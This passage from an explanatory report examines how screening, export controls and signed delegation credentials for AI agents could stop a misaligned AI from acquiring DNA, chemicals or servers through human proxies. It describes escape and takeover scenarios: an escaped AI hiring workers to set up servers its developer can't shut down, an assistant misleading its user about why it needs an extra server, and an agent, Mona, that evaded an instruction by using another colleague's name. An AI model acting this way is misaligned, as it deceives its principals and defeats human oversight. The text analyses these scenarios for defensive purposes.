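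Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation's warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, buys unusual quantities or refuses to show identification. A deceived helper might well show the first sign, because someone who has agreed to collect a drum of chemicals for an online employer may not know what the employer's business does with it.

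A determined buyer can still prepare a convincing story. Before his attacks in Norway in 2011, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farming business and bought fertiliser for his bomb through it, a purchase that fitted its stated trade. Norway's official inquiry found that customs officers had passed his name to the security police months before the attacks because he had bought from a chemicals supplier in Poland, but the police did not follow it up in time. The present EU rules did not apply in Norway then, but a report made under them would also be useless if nobody investigated it.

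### After the sale

Export controls have dealt with false purposes and resold goods for much longer. An American company that wants to export sensitive equipment often needs a licence, and it names the foreign buyer and the intended use in its application. Officials can visit the buyer before they grant the licence, and again after delivery to check that the equipment is still there. The government also advises exporters to watch for warning signs, such as a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business or a buyer who turns down the usual installation and training.

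These controls can fail if the first sale takes place inside the country. In *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office describes how its investigators used a front company and false identities to buy sensitive equipment from American suppliers. They then mailed dummy versions of several items abroad, and no one stopped them. Sellers of equipment with both civilian and military uses had no legal duty to check the background of American customers. The test shows that a front company could satisfy the seller and then send the goods to someone the seller had never heard of, but not how often real buyers do this.

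Follow-up visits would work less well for DNA than for machines. An inspector can look for a machine's serial number, and a missing machine is evidence that the buyer has passed it on. But laboratories routinely copy DNA, so an inspector who finds the original still can't tell whether the buyer has passed on a copy.

The US health guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* asks people who hold synthetic DNA to check that each new recipient is legitimate and to keep a record of the transfer. This should stop an honest scientist from handing material to a stranger and may later help investigators, but it would not stop a scientist who is working for the stranger.

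### Costs and gains

Checking customers costs far more than checking sequences. Acelas and colleagues cite £0.10 per order for sequence screening and £0.95 for customer checks on gene-length orders. For orders that the software flags, the figures are £0.53 and £73. These costs discourage companies from screening, and the checks annoy some customers. Carter and colleagues heard from providers who feared that even the phrase "customer legitimacy" would offend people.

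The checks are also harder on some honest researchers than on others. A professor at a famous university has a staff page, many publications and an official email address, while a student or a new company may have almost no public record. Providers told Carter and colleagues that some genuine scientists at established universities in sub-Saharan Africa write from private email accounts. Esvelt also expects the new American policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays several scientists' comments to the journal *Science*.

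AI can take over some of this work. Acelas and colleagues had language models look up 41 customers' employers, email addresses, publications and any sanctions against them. The best model was right about what to flag 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for two human experts, and the cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's review of the results. But all 41 profiles were based on real researchers who weren't trying to deceive anyone. An AI's front company would look more like the invented company that fooled eight of the ten set-ups.

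The benefit of screening is hard to measure because nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented, if any. A rough calculation shows how small the benefit could be and still justify the expense. Suppose providers worldwide received 100,000 flagged orders a year and spent £73 checking each customer, or £7.3 million in all. If a pandemic would cost £1 trillion, the checks would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 1 in 137,000. The number of orders is invented, and the calculation leaves out researchers' lost time, which could easily be worth more than the checks cost. Even if the total cost were ten times higher, the checks would need to lower the yearly chance by only about 1 in 13,700.

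This seems to justify asking about purpose when an order is flagged, but not questioning every customer. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes goals for 2030 along these lines: more than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate users to buy. The IBBIS forms take the same approach. Most customers never order a sequence of concern, so they only have to give basic details.

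Purpose checks are weakest against people whose jobs give them a good reason to handle dangerous material. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before trial, and the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, no question about purpose would have stopped him, because working with anthrax was his job. A DNA provider's form would be unlikely to stop an AI that won over someone in a similar position, though the scientist's colleagues might notice something.

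王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparations, which help against any outbreak, whatever its cause.

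## Credentials that say who answers for an agent

When a biosafety officer signs a DNA order, a second person vouches for the purchase. Engineers are designing a similar credential for AI agents, called a delegation attestation, which is a signed statement that an accountable person authorised an agent to do specified things. If sellers, banks and marketplaces all required one, an unauthorised AI would have none to show unless it found a person willing to sign.

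### Being human and being accountable

A personhood credential shows that an account holder is human but not who they are, so it doesn't identify anyone to bill or sue. Accountability means being able to find the responsible party afterwards and make them explain, pay or stand trial. Although a company isn't human, it is often easier to hold accountable than an anonymous person with a World ID, because it has a registered address, assets and directors.

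*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets a website or another agent verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has permitted the action. The human's identity can rest on anything from an email account to a much stronger digital ID. The choice matters because an AI could open an email account for itself.

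### From a signature to a purchase

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons like "Sign in with Google". Suppose Marta, who runs a small web-hosting company, wants her AI assistant to buy second-hand servers.

1. Marta signs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a signed digital record) with information about her.
2. She registers the assistant with the provider, and the assistant gets an ID token of its own. The company that supplies the assistant could do this for her in the background.
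3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the assistant may do, when the permission expires and where a seller can check whether she has cancelled it.
4. The assistant shows the tokens to a seller.
5. The seller checks the signatures, the expiry date, any cancellation and whether the purchase is within the limits. If anything is wrong, it refuses.

Marta signs with a private key that only she holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature matches the text. If the assistant changed a $2,000 limit to $20,000, the signature would no longer match.

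Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, expresses the seller's decision as a function:

Verify(*C*, *π*, *Δ*, *P*, *S*) → true or false

*C* is the set of credentials, *π* is proof that the agent controls their keys, and *Δ* is the chain of grants that links the agent to someone the seller trusts. *P* is the seller's policy, and *S* is current information about cancellations. The answer is true only if every check passes.

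There may be a chain because the assistant can pass part of the job to another agent. Each grant may only narrow the one before it:

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂

Here *A*₀ is everything Marta may do, *A*₁ is what she lets the assistant do, and *A*₂ is what the assistant lets a delivery-booking agent do. If the assistant has a $2,000 limit, it could let the booking agent spend $300 on delivery, but not $3,000.

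Narrowing each grant doesn't limit total spending. If the assistant gave five agents $2,000 each, every grant would obey the rule, but together the agents could spend $10,000. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes a solution in which the system sets money aside before it approves each payment, so two simultaneous requests can't both draw on the same remaining budget.

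Cancellation can also be incomplete. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called VERA in which a shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is valid. This suits a company where two managers use the same agent, but under this rule a misaligned AI with two human sponsors could stay available after one sponsor's authorisation was cancelled.

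Attestations are most useful for limiting agents that people have knowingly put to work. South and colleagues recommend strict, machine-readable limits on the files, accounts and websites an agent can use, because a model can misread an instruction in ordinary language or be tricked. When the service enforces the limits, they hold even if the model is misaligned. Andon Labs told Mona to stop using a colleague's name, and Mona then used a second colleague's name. An email system that only sent messages under Mona's own name would not have relied on Mona to follow the instruction.

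An agent can still do harm while staying within its limits. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to identical inputs.

### What companies are building

Payment companies have moved fastest, because a shop that sells to an agent wants proof that the cardholder agreed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, a customer who is present signs a "mandate" for the exact goods and price, while one who will be away signs it in advance with conditions, such as a maximum price. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, has agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell an agent Visa has vetted from a malicious bot.

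The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that promotes replacing passwords with passkeys, announced in April that it would develop common standards for agents. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments.

World offers a credential that proves less. Its AgentKit, also called World ID for Agents, lets a person delegate "Proofs" about themselves to an agent, which can present them to other platforms. World included AgentKit in its October 2026 suite for banks, though Abrams notes that the suite combines existing products. World calls an agent carrying these proofs a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

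Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* explains that World's AgentKit lets a site confirm that an agent is acting for a verified human. But a cheated worker can't learn from this confirmation which human to sue. World has also struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to enrol, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

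Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. They also find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single grant well but cannot handle a chain of several. A seller that demanded full attestations today would turn away most honest agents.

### When the human works for the agent

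All these systems certify an agent that acts for a human. The FIDO Alliance's three aims are to let users give agents verifiable instructions, let services confirm that an agent represents a user, and keep an agent's purchases within limits the user controls. When a misaligned AI has human helpers, the humans act for the agent instead.

The proposed credentials cannot truthfully record this. In Saavedra Martinez's design, a chain always starts with a principal who is a person or an organisation, though the delegate can be a person, an organisation or an agent. Blackburn and colleagues state the same rule, calling an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it". A chain from Marta through her assistant to a hired worker is therefore valid, but one that starts with an agent is not.

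This is a good rule because an AI without a sponsor fails the check. But a human proxy can supply the missing signature at the top of the chain. Every signature is then genuine, and the seller learns who accepted responsibility but not who gave that person the idea.

The current designs also leave out the worker. They let shops, banks and other agents check an agent's authority, but on a site such as RentAHuman, the person taking the job most needs to check it. South and colleagues propose mutual checks between agents, so that a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent would verify each other before discussing a claim. A marketplace could give its workers the same right to verify the agents that hire them.

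### A job plugging in servers

Suppose an agent offers a worker $120 to collect three servers from a seller, take them to a rented office and plug them in. Marta might want this done for her company, but an escaped AI might want it too, because it would then have computers that its developer can't switch off. For the worker to know who gives the orders, the attestation would have to include the following.

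| Statement in the attestation | What it tells the worker |
|---|---|
| Marta's company accepts responsibility, and a named provider has verified her identity | Whom to contact, sue or report |
| An AI agent writes the instructions, and a named company runs it | That the messages come from software |
| Marta decided on this job and is not acting for anyone else | Whether there is another principal |
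| The servers are for her customers, and she will control them | What the job is for and who gets the goods |
| The job covers three servers and one address, pays $120 and ends on Friday | When the agent asks for something she didn't approve |
| The agent may hire one worker, who may not pass the job on | Whether anyone else can join the chain |
| The provider supplies a phone number and a page that shows cancellations | Whether she still stands behind the job |

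Blackburn and colleagues' record of a grant already includes many of these details, such as who made the grant, its purpose and limits, and whether the agent can pass it on. But it doesn't include whether the person who made the grant is following someone else's instructions. The third statement in the table covers this, and works much like the "actual buyer" question on the American gun form.

The worker's app would check the signatures, and a cautious worker would also call Marta on the number from the identity provider. An AI with no human behind it could not supply the first statement, so the marketplace would reject the job before any worker saw it.

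### Willing and deceived signatories

Suppose Marta is working for an escaped AI that pays her well. She signs the whole attestation, and when the worker calls, she confirms it. Cryptography can't expose the lie, because her signature proves only that she signed the text. If lying on the attestation were a crime, as it is on the gun form, she would at least be taking a risk, and she might want more money for it.

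An AI could instead pose as an overseas hosting firm and hire her as its regional manager. She might believe the firm wants the servers for its customers. She would then hesitate over the third statement, because she didn't decide on the job and is acting for someone else. If she answers truthfully, the marketplace can demand an attestation from the firm, and the AI has to find another person to sign it. Each honest answer brings the marketplace one step closer to the AI, until it reaches someone who lies or finds that no person is behind the firm.

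In a third version, Marta runs a real company and the misaligned AI is the assistant she uses every day. It tells her the company needs three servers when two would do, and plans to use the third for itself. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many approval requests start to grant them without reading them. Marta approves the order, and everything in the attestation is true as far as she knows.

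Blackburn and colleagues would tie her approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the exact details of the payment. If the assistant later changed the amount or the recipient, the digest would no longer match and the payment would fail. The assistant could still mislead her about why she should approve the payment, but the spending limit and the expiry date would restrict how much it could take.

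In all three versions, investigators would have someone to question. A signature also makes it harder for a person to disown what an agent did. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of denial among the threats to such systems. But accountability alone doesn't prevent harm. If the AI has already copied itself from the servers to other computers, arresting Marta won't remove those copies.

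One signatory could also cover many jobs. A marketplace could limit how many jobs each signatory has open at once. With a limit of 20, an AI that wanted 1,000 jobs done at the same time would need 50 signatories instead of one. If each again had a one per cent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that it stayed secret would fall from 99 to about 61 per cent. Businesses that needed more workers could apply for a higher limit and accept closer scrutiny. An AI could still get around the limit by spreading its jobs over several marketplaces, unless they shared their records.

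### Who owes the worker $120

Software can't be a party to a contract, so when an agent hires someone, the other party is normally the person or company that uses the agent. South and colleagues note that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, recognises that automated processes can help to form contracts. They also describe the older doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for what an agent does if an outsider reasonably believes the agent has permission, even if the principal never gave it.

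If Marta told her assistant to offer $80 and it offered $120, her company might therefore owe the full $120. An attestation that showed the worker the $80 limit could weaken the worker's claim, though, because the worker couldn't then reasonably rely on a promise of more.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The case involved a simple chatbot and a company that was easy to find. South and colleagues write that it remains uncertain how the law of agency will adapt to systems that learn and act independently. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction has created a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions.

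A worker hired by an escaped AI might have no enforceable contract with anyone, except perhaps the marketplace. But a human proxy who knowingly signed for the AI would probably owe the wages. Under a general rule of American agency law, someone who makes a contract for a principal they know can't legally make one becomes a party to it.

### Duties to disclose an AI

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that companies design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule would cover an agent that interviewed baristas in Stockholm today, but Mona hired its staff a few months before the rule took effect.

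The United States has no federal law on AI identity, and state laws vary. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. The ban covers sales of services, so it might protect a freelancer whom an agent hires, but only if someone intended to deceive them. Utah requires businesses to admit that they are using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine requires them to tell consumers that they are talking to a chatbot if it could pass for a human. These two laws protect a business's customers, so they don't cover the workers it hires.

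Disclosure laws depend on having a company or person to punish, and there may be none for an escaped AI. If a human helper copies the AI's messages into a chat by hand, the worker is corresponding with a human, so a law about AI systems that interact directly with people may not apply. Even a worker who was told that the requester is an AI wouldn't know who is responsible for it.

### Names, pseudonyms and sealed identities

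A woman who has left a violent partner might hire a stranger to collect her belongings and have good reason not to give the worker her name or new address. A rule requiring a name on every job would endanger her in order to catch an AI that probably isn't involved. South and colleagues warn of another privacy risk, that identity providers could track a person's agents from one service to the next. They suggest using a different pseudonym for each service or credentials that reveal only the facts a task requires.

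The people who proposed personhood credentials favour this minimal approach, and so does World. A credential that omits the person's name can't leak it, but the worker with the servers wouldn't be able to use it to find out whom to call.

Ramil and colleagues want every agent's actions tied to a responsible human. They also suggest setting aside collateral, which could compensate victims without revealing a name, though an AI with money could supply the deposit itself. Blackburn and colleagues want a record of who in an organisation may authorise what. This suits payments between businesses, which usually know each other's names already. But Blackburn and all four colleagues are executives of the company that sells the system.

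Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to argue that a platform free to reject any agent can use safety as an excuse to protect its own business, while agents with an unconditional right of access would impose some of their risks on other people. As a compromise, they propose that platforms must accept agents whose authorisation is explicit, revocable and open to audit, but may refuse others. A human proxy could also meet these conditions, so the compromise does more to keep access fair for honest users than to expose a hidden principal.

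The identity provider could also keep the name sealed, confirming to the worker that an accountable person had signed and revealing the name only if a court ordered it. The woman collecting her belongings would stay anonymous to the stranger, while the police could still trace the person behind a suspicious job. This requires trusting the provider and the courts, so it would do little to protect an activist whose government controls both. Where courts are independent, a sealed name seems enough for a job like moving furniture. A worker asked to connect servers for a stranger, or a company asked to make DNA from a dangerous virus, has good reason to insist on a name and a phone call.
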